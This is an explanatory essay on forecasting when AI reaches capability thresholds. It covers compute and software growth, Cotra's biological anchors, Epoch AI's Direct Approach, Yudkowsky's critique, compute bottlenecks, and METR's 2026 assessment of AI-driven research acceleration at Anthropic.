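These runs would not distinguish a backlog of old research from a recent burst of discovery, because both appear as software progress. To tell them apart, the developer would also have to train one model with its recipe from the end of 2024 and another with its recipe from the end of 2025, using the same budget each time. Similar gains from one recipe to the next would support the delayed scale-up, while a much larger gain in 2026 would support faster discovery. To test for an artefact, OpenAI could measure all 13 models on web pages, books and other companies' code, and report the loss per character.

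Outsiders without access to any of this can use the price of computation as a weaker signal. Todd suggests that prices would tend to rise if algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips, since better software makes each chip worth more. But a surge in demand for AI services would raise prices even if algorithms had not improved.

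## Forecasting the date at which a threshold is reached

To turn growth rates into a date, a forecaster also needs a target level of ability and an estimate of how much computation it requires. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimate is difficult because nobody has yet trained a model that reaches that level.

### The procedure

1. State the threshold precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a model had passed it. "Completes 80% of software tasks that take an expert a month" is usable, while "human-level AI" is not.
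2. Estimate R, the training compute that today's methods would need to reach the threshold.
3. Find C, the training compute of today's leading models, and project its annual growth factor, g.
4. Choose an annual rate of software progress, s, for the same group of models.
5. Calculate when effective compute, measured relative to today's methods, reaches the requirement. It grows by a factor of g × s a year, so the wait in years is t = log(R/C) / log(g × s).
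6. Work out how large the training run would be at that date, C × g^t, and check that someone could build it.

Suppose that C is 10^26 operations, R is 10^30, and training compute grows 4.3-fold a year from January 2027.

| Annual software progress | Years to the threshold | Date | Operations in the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | April 2033 | 10^30 |
| 2-fold | 4.3 | April 2031 | 5 × 10^28 |
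| 3-fold | 3.6 | August 2030 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | June 2029 | 4 × 10^27 |

The check in step 6 uses the last column. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of US data centres could have enough power by 2030 for a training run of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 operations, and that chip production would allow about 9 × 10^29. The run in the threefold row is at the bottom of the range for power, so it looks feasible. With no software progress, the run would slightly exceed the chip limit for 2030, but the developer would have three more years to build it.

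Some forecasters lower the compute requirement each year instead of raising effective compute. The two methods give the same date when effective compute is calculated as a × C.

### Spreading the requirement over several orders of magnitude

Few forecasters would claim to know R to within a factor of ten, so the next table shows the wait in years for a range of values of R, with the other assumptions unchanged.

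| Requirement | 2-fold software progress | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10^30 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10^32 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 10^38 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 7.3 |

With threefold software progress, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by 0.9 years, so raising R from 10^28 to 10^32 delays it by 3.6 years. Uncertainty about software progress has half that effect when R is 10^30, where twofold progress gives a date 1.8 years later than tenfold progress. Uncertainty about the growth of training compute has a similar effect, since twofold growth a year instead of fivefold adds 1.7 years.

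For distant thresholds, the growth rates matter more than the requirement, R, because an error in a rate compounds over the whole period. If R is about 10^38, the date differs by 5.5 years depending on whether software progress is twofold or tenfold a year. Varying R from 100 times lower to 100 times higher changes the date by only 3.6 years. The two uncertainties affect the date about equally when the threshold is eight orders of magnitude away.

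A probability distribution for R gives the probability of reaching the threshold by each date. Suppose log10(R) is normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 2. About 2% of the distribution lies below 10^26, an amount of computation that developers have already used without reaching the threshold, so the forecaster removes this part and scales up the rest. With threefold software progress, the chance of reaching the threshold is 5% within one year, 35% within three and 78% within five. The three-year figure would be 26% with twofold progress and 67% with tenfold, so a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should average over several rates as well.

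### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known forecast of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra wrote the draft report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and based the requirement on comparisons with biology. For her main estimates she used this formula:

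training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations per second that the model performs when it runs at human speed. Cotra multiplied an estimate of about 10^15 for the human brain by ten, because the designs of 2020 seemed unsophisticated. P is the number of parameters. From existing networks, she estimated about 30 operations per second for each parameter, which gives roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which she took from scaling laws.

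H is the horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to work on an example before the result shows whether a change in its behaviour helped. This is almost immediate when a model predicts the next word, but a model learning to run a business might need months or years of simulated experience for each lesson. Cotra thought that short horizons would be enough for much useful work, such as handling customer-service calls. But transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years.

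She considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called this her largest source of uncertainty. The requirement is proportional to H, and a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the choice of H alone can change it by seven orders of magnitude.

She used the formula for three of her six anchors, one each for short, medium and long horizons. The lifetime anchor uses the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. The evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The last two columns of the table give her assumptions about future software progress.

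| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

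Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low (Epoch AI, *Grokking bioanchors*). She then projected the price of computation and the most anyone would spend on a training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) rounds the median to 2050.

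### Why the median was so late

Halving times of 2 to 3.5 years mean that the compute needed falls only 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. Later estimates for language models range from a little under threefold to tenfold or more a year.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to this input. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition experiment, which gave a rate of 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI, and because a transformative model might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

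Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap between Cotra's typical rate of 1.3-fold and a rate of threefold to the choice of image recognition at AlexNet's level, an easy target on which researchers had already found the large improvements. That choice explains about two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and Cotra's downward adjustment from 1.7-fold explains the rest.

The effect on the date can be calculated from the distance to the threshold and the growth rate of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from GPT-3 at about twelve orders of magnitude. It also cites a 2025 review by John Crox that compares the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's figures. In that comparison, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the assumed 3.6-fold. The table separates the two causes of the difference.

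| Growth in training compute | Software progress | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (assumed) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 21 |
| 3.6-fold (observed) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 18 |
| 2.8-fold (assumed) | 3-fold (observed) | 13 |
| 3.6-fold (observed) | 3-fold (observed) | 12 |

Correcting the figure for software progress alone removes eight of the nine years. The first row's final date, about 2041, is earlier than Cotra's median, partly because growth slows later in the century in her model. Crox made the same correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

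Cotra's limits on total software progress also look too low. At threefold a year, progress would reach the hundredfold limit for the short-horizon anchor in a little over four years, yet she meant that limit to hold until 2100.

The forecast seemed so confident because its date reflected none of the uncertainty about growth. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the requirement ranged from about 10^24 to 10^50 operations, while the price of computation, software progress and spending each had a single projected path. This omission matters a great deal when the threshold is twelve orders of magnitude away. The comment also predicted that correcting it would make the date later, on the grounds that Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic. A reader replied that more uncertainty about growth makes both very early and very late dates more likely, and the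 forecast date turned out to be too late.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a forecast that estimates the computation required from a language-model scaling law instead of from the brain. The method, called the Direct Approach, is based on the idea that a model can do an expert's work if nobody can tell its output from the expert's. For a task such as writing scientific papers, the question is how much text a judge has to read before spotting the difference.

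Pretraining loss provides the link to computation. The reducible part of the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the real pattern of human text. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, so halving the reducible loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs. The calculation has four steps, shown here with the middle of Epoch AI's ranges and a judge who wants odds of 9 to 1:

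1. Choose how much text should be needed to expose the model. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the middle (on a logarithmic scale) is about 21,000. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600.
2. Divide by a factor for human slowness, because people notice less than an ideal judge would. Epoch AI's median is 53, which leaves about 400 tokens.
3. Find the reducible loss at which an ideal judge needs 400 tokens. Odds of 9 to 1 take ln 9, or 2.2, units of evidence, so the loss must be 2.2/400, or 0.0055.
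4. Use the scaling law to find the training compute that gives this loss. With the constants that Epoch AI used, the answer is about 10^34 operations.

The result is extremely sensitive to the first two steps. With those constants, the exponent γ is about 0.15, so making the text ten times as long raises the required computation about three-million-fold. Epoch AI's range for the length of text alone covers thirteen orders of magnitude. The factor for human slowness comes from a poll of its staff, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input. The calculation assumes that the scaling law holds for eight orders of magnitude beyond 10^26.

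Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less computation than imitating human text this closely. To allow for this, it moves each requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 operations on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^34 becomes about 3 × 10^31. It also reduces the probability of low requirements, since training runs of about 10^25 operations had not produced transformative AI.

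For software progress, Epoch AI started from an estimate for computer vision of 2.5-fold a year and adjusted it using another staff poll. The model's median date was 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as an extrapolation of current trends, not as its authors' overall view.

The Direct Approach and Cotra's report give overlapping ranges for the computation required, but this is weak evidence that either is right. Both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and both methods assume that scaling laws for neural networks hold far beyond the data.

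### Yudkowsky's objection

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects the whole procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the date depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. He concludes that ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast.

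He illustrates the problem with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how a brain or a future AI would use computation than about how they use energy.

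Estimating how much computation today's methods would need raises the same difficulty. Researchers are always looking for methods that need less, and over several decades they will probably find one that nobody can describe now. The first system to reach the threshold might not have parameters, training examples or a horizon length as the formula defines them. Allowing for software progress does not solve this, because it assumes that people will use the same methods with less computation.

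Yudkowsky also tests the idea that extra computation can make up for missing knowledge. If software progress only halves the computation needed for a given result every two or three years, methods from before the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice its computation. Methods from 2006 should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the world's best players. He finds both implausible. In 2006, researchers could not train networks with many layers, and making shallow networks larger helped little. In 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 different models. Its designers had no standard way to get a better result by putting the same effort into one larger model.

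Later experiments support him on this point. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves that put the transformer's advantage over older networks at several hundredfold by 10^22 operations, far more than twofold. Using a faster rate of progress makes the forecast do less badly on the test but does not remove the difficulty. At threefold a year, fifteen years of progress is equivalent to a 14-million-fold increase in computation, and it is doubtful that the methods of 2006 could have used that much more computation productively.

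His historical argument is weaker. He says the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. Readers of the post replied that Moravec, in his book, expected a supercomputer to have enough power in 2010 but human-level machine intelligence to arrive about 40 years after 1988.

The procedure can account for part of the objection. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that no amount of computation would let today's methods reach the threshold. The 78% chance of reaching it within five years, from the example above, then falls to 54%. The forecaster should add back some chance that a new method arrives in that time and succeeds, but can't estimate that chance from trends in computation.

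### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacks assumptions that Cotra's report does not make. He uses the report to bound the date of transformative AI, without assuming that developers will build it the way the report describes. On his blog, Cold Takes, he explains that the method estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as the brain on the hardest human tasks, and when someone could afford it. If researchers find a cheaper way, transformative AI arrives sooner and the bound still holds.

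This answers the objection that future methods will be different, but only if the computation-heavy method would work. Yudkowsky doubted that, suspecting that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In his essay, he imagines Open Philanthropy replying that an estimate cannot be both uninformative and predictably too high. He concedes that this has some force, and answers that the estimate provides little information about the date and that he has other reasons for expecting AI sooner.

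Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented that if the methods of 2020 stop benefiting from more computation at some point, the amount they would need may be astronomical or may not exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasts, answered that 10^35 operations would probably be enough, and reported that Cotra put the chance at about 50%. The estimate of R therefore depends partly on a judgement about whether the methods of 2020 can work at all.

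Carl Shulman thinks computation deserves the most attention in a forecast, whichever route developers take, because he credits it with much of the progress in software. Comparisons with biology can narrow the range of estimates for how much computation is needed. The amount used by a search as wasteful as evolution is a rough upper limit, and the amount needed is unlikely to be less than an insect's brain uses. Between such limits, a forecaster can spread the probability fairly evenly over orders of magnitude.

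On this view, the chance of success in a given year depends on how much of the range developers cover in that year. If the range runs from 10^26 to 10^41, each order of magnitude gets 6.7% of the probability. Thirteenfold annual growth in effective compute covers 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or 7.4% of the probability. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold, it would cover about 1% a year. Rapid growth is therefore a reason to expect the threshold sooner, even for someone who doesn't know which method will reach it.

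Shulman's argument answers the claim that computation is uninformative, but not the objection that a necessary idea may be missing. An even spread depends on more computation continuing to lead to methods that can use it, and his evidence is that it usually has. A forecaster who finds this evidence convincing can use a wide, flat distribution for R, while one who does not should keep a large share of the probability for "never with today's methods".

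### What has happened since 2021

No new approach has replaced training large neural networks. Astral Codex Ten identifies only two changes in the main trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Astral Codex Ten considers the second change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky described. Scaling has worked for longer than he expected, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling in 2026. However, much of the improvement between GPT-4o and o3 came from reasoning training, which adds some support to his suspicion that scaling up text prediction alone would not be enough.

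The main error in Cotra's forecast was in the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. If the much earlier dates that most forecasters now give are closer to the truth, her forecast was also too late, as he predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected an early date because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better while they waited. So far, events have followed the first route, although he put more weight on the second.

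The best evidence for Shulman and Karnofsky's view is that correcting two growth rates, without changing the model's structure, was enough to bring its forecast date into line with current forecasts. That agreement doesn't test the model's estimate of how much computation is required, though, since current forecasts could also be wrong.

GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train, a little over six years after GPT-3. If software has improved threefold a year since 2020, this is roughly equivalent on Cotra's scale to 9 × 10^29 operations with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime anchor's median but below the short-horizon anchor's. If software has improved tenfold a year, the equivalent is about 2 × 10^33, well above the short-horizon median and close to the genome anchor's. AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but whether this counts against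 the short-horizon anchor depends on which rate of software progress is right.

### Common errors

A forecaster can count a scale-dependent gain twice. If they estimate R by extending the scaling curve of today's transformers, the estimate already includes everything transformers gain from larger training runs. Adding a rate of software progress measured against LSTMs then counts the transformer's growing advantage again. If this effect contributes a factor of 1.8 to a threefold annual rate, removing it leaves a factor of about 1.7, and the wait in the main example rises from 3.6 to 4.7 years.

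Using a catch-up rate to forecast when the frontier will reach a threshold usually makes the date too early. Scher's median of 16-fold a year is a catch-up rate, and the first developer to reach a new threshold can't train on a leader's output as followers can. Using 16-fold in the main example would shorten the wait from 3.6 to 2.2 years.

A similar mistake is to combine growth in the largest training runs with software progress among the best models. If training compute for the best models grew only threefold in two and a half years (1.55-fold a year), the wait with tenfold software progress is 3.4 years instead of 2.4.

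Rates of algorithmic progress measured on pretraining loss are hard to apply when the threshold is a set of tasks. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold a year leaves out post-training, and with that rate the main example reaches its threshold in 3.8 years. If post-training adds another threefold each year, as Anthropic has informally suggested, the time falls to 2.6 years. The starting requirement is also hard to estimate, because a loss curve doesn't show which loss corresponds to finishing a month-long project.

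If a threshold is defined in terms of tasks, a forecaster can avoid the conversion by extending a trend that is also measured in tasks. For example, if the time horizon of AI models is eight hours and doubles every three and a half months, it will reach a working month of 160 hours in about 15 months. This method doesn't require an estimate of R, but it can't show how much later the date would be if training compute stopped growing.

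## Forecasting when computation or algorithms stop improving

The simplest way to forecast what happens when one input stops improving is to set its growth to zero and leave the other's unchanged. With no growth in training compute and threefold annual software progress, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 6.3 years. This is a fair estimate if a law caps the size of training runs while companies keep adding chips for research. If a shortage of chips, power or money limits both training and research compute, software progress slows down too, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

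Economists have a standard equation for research that shows how much slower it might get:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithm quality and E is research compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and k is a constant. If E stops growing, A still improves, but its percentage growth falls as A rises. The table shows the total software gain after research compute stops growing, for two illustrative values of β and a starting rate of threefold annual progress.

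| Years after the freeze | Old rate continues | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 3 | 27-fold | 7-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 5 | 243-fold | 14-fold | 6.5-fold |

A thousandfold gain would take more than 50 years with β at 0.5, and about 900 years with β at 1. These figures assume that research compute is the only input to research, so they are a pessimistic extreme.

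### A slowdown in computation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this equation to forecast METR's time horizon. Their argument has five steps:

1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute.
2. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore γ × (growth of C + growth of A). γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and the growth rates are continuous ones, so they add.
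3. When research compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. With compute growing as fast as it has been, A gets most of the way there in months.
4. If a company spends constant shares of its compute on training and on research, both grow at the same rate as the total. The growth of the time horizon is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth of total compute.
5. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and total compute grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant as well.

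If γ stays constant, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves its continuous growth rate. A horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would then double every 14. A forecaster who instead assumed software progress stayed at threefold a year would expect a doubling time of 9.7 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models that differ in size but use nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text regardless of size, and correcting for such imbalances between model size and training data raised the figure to 95%. The test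 covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that the spending will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI can do tasks that take people a month, with a 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

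The more demanding milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, progress that would have taken one year takes four, and progress that would have taken two years takes eight. The delay therefore depends heavily on how close AI is to the milestone when growth slows.

The premise of constant growth has since weakened. The time horizon has been doubling about twice as fast since 2024 as before, so under the proportional rule compute growth would also have had to double. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. If that is right, the speedup is a one-off gain, and forecasters should not include it in the long-run ratio.

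The forecast also assumes that research labour never limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a self-sustaining acceleration in software, and that their model applies only until one begins.

### Whether research labour can replace research compute

To include labour, economists use the constant-elasticity formula:

pace of software progress = [α·E^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

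L is research labour, from people or AI systems, and E, L and the pace all equal 1 today. The weight α sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative. In that case, adding labour while compute stays fixed raises the pace only up to a ceiling.

When ρ is zero, the elasticity is one and the formula becomes E^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version of this simpler form that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed:

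pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Research would go 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labour and the same compute, and 2.8 times as fast with ten times the compute and the same labour.

The table shows the pace under the full formula when compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
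|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the last three rows are almost the same, yet their ceilings range from 32 to infinity.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu directly estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and a company that can easily replace one with the other should respond by shifting strongly towards compute. In their baseline specification, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

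Their other specification counts experiments instead of operations. It divides a company's research compute by the size of a leading model's training run, because it assumes that researchers learn most from experiments close to that size. Training runs grew so fast that companies could run few more of these experiments per researcher, even though each operation was cheaper. The estimated elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

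The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The estimate also uses little data, from four companies over a decade, and assumes that each company chose its mix of staff and chips to minimise costs.

Tom Davidson argues for a weak bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was answering Epoch AI, which had pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Estimates from the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, but Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research:

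- Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A world full of AI researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
- The data cover changes in the number of workers. AI labour would also get smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher matched a company's best.
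- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them at a given level of capability.
- A ceiling below 10 seems implausible to him, given how much an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could do by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and working at smaller scale.

Of these, the point about experiments that need less computation is most relevant to the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's specifications. Davidson notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough computation to run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computation. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. However, some of the software progress measured in those years came from old methods becoming more valuable in larger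 runs, which could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ones.

Davidson bases his argument about the ceiling on his own judgement and on conversations with researchers, so someone who finds a ceiling of 6 plausible has little reason to change their mind. He calls that position viable. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

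Human hiring alone would do little to offset a compute slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model that includes labour. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and grows 1.5-fold a year, λ/β is 1, and compute growth again slows from fourfold to twofold a year, the time horizon grows at 55% of its old pace, compared with 50% in the version without labour. Research labour would have to grow about tenfold a year to cancel the slowdown, and only AI could supply that much.

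### When software progress accelerates itself

If AI systems do the research, better software increases the supply of research labour, because the same chips can run more of these systems or better ones. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a disagreement about how strong this feedback would be. Some people expect it to produce several years of progress in one year. Others accept that progress would speed up but expect a shortage of compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, to prevent runaway acceleration.

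The research equation gives the condition for acceleration. Let r = λ/β, the number of times algorithm quality A eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. If AI labour is the only input and grows in proportion to A, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so software progress speeds up by itself when r is above one and slows down when r is below one. If β is 1, each doubling of algorithm quality takes 19% less time than the one before when r is 1.3, and 15% more time when r is 0.8.

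The condition is harder to meet when the supply of research compute is fixed. In the labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 form, only the labour part grows with A, so r has to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If better algorithms also proportionally reduce the compute that every experiment needs, as Davidson suggests they could, the number of experiments grows with A too, and r only has to be above one. If ρ is negative and experiments don't come to need less compute, extra labour eventually adds nothing, so any acceleration is temporary.

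A forecaster can estimate r from past data by dividing the logarithm of annual software progress by the logarithm of annual growth in research input. Suppose research compute grew fourfold a year and research staff grew 1.5-fold. With the weights above, research input grew 4^0.45 × 1.5^0.55, or 2.3-fold. If software improved threefold a year, r is log 3 / log 2.3, or about 1.3.

Gains that depend on scale can reverse this result. The transformer's growing advantage over older networks could account for a factor of about 1.8 in measured annual progress while training compute grows 4.3-fold. That factor disappears if training compute stops growing, so a forecast of software improving on its own should not count it towards r.

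| Measured software progress | r from the measured rate | r without the 1.8-fold factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold a year | 2.7 | 2.0 |

With threefold progress, the correction changes the forecast from self-acceleration to a slowdown, while with tenfold progress r stays above both thresholds. The right correction is probably smaller than 1.8 for rates that compare recent models, since almost all of them are transformers. Even so, the disagreement over the rate of software progress matters more here than in an ordinary forecast, because the rate can determine whether progress accelerates at all.

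If compute stayed fixed, researchers could also miss good ideas, because some methods look unpromising in small experiments. Josephson cites multi-query attention, which researchers tested mainly on small models in 2019 and which became important later in larger models such as Google's PaLM.

### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI labour is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March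 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

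*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a faster trend.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which fits the suggestion that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause of the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

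Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a forecaster would most like to see.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Larger training runs supply part of that progress, and their contribution has not sped up, so software must advance more than twice as fast to make up the difference, and Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The multiple depends on software's share of past progress. It is 2.6 if software accounted for 61%, which corresponds to tenfold annual software progress, and 3.3 if software accounted for 43%, which corresponds to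 threefold annual progress.

Labour has to rise by a larger factor than software progress does, because it is only one input to research. Cotra assumes that software progress speeds up 2 to 3 times and weights labour and compute equally, so she squares the speed-up to get 4 to 9 times the labour. If labour's weight is 0.55, the range is 3.5 to 7.4 times. Her guess for today is about 10 times, because several months of faster progress have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

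In the research equation, a one-off increase in labour raises the pace of progress for a while, but the pace gradually falls back towards its old level as ideas become harder to find. A lasting doubling of the pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing. If AI assistance stopped improving today, Anthropic's extra speed would fade, even if its researchers kept their current tools.

A tenfold gain in labour is hard to confirm from outside. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be much larger. But the study covers one well-defined programming task,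 and research also includes choosing questions and waiting for experiments to finish.

### Whether research compute deserves some of the credit

Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but disputes AI's share of it. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each extra unit of research compute becomes more valuable, because more good ideas are waiting for a test. If a unit of compute costs the same however much the company uses, and a unit of progress is worth the same to it, the company should increase research compute K-fold as well. The pace of software progress then rises by

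K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of this increase and research compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is divided in the same proportions, AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other factors for the remaining 20%. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

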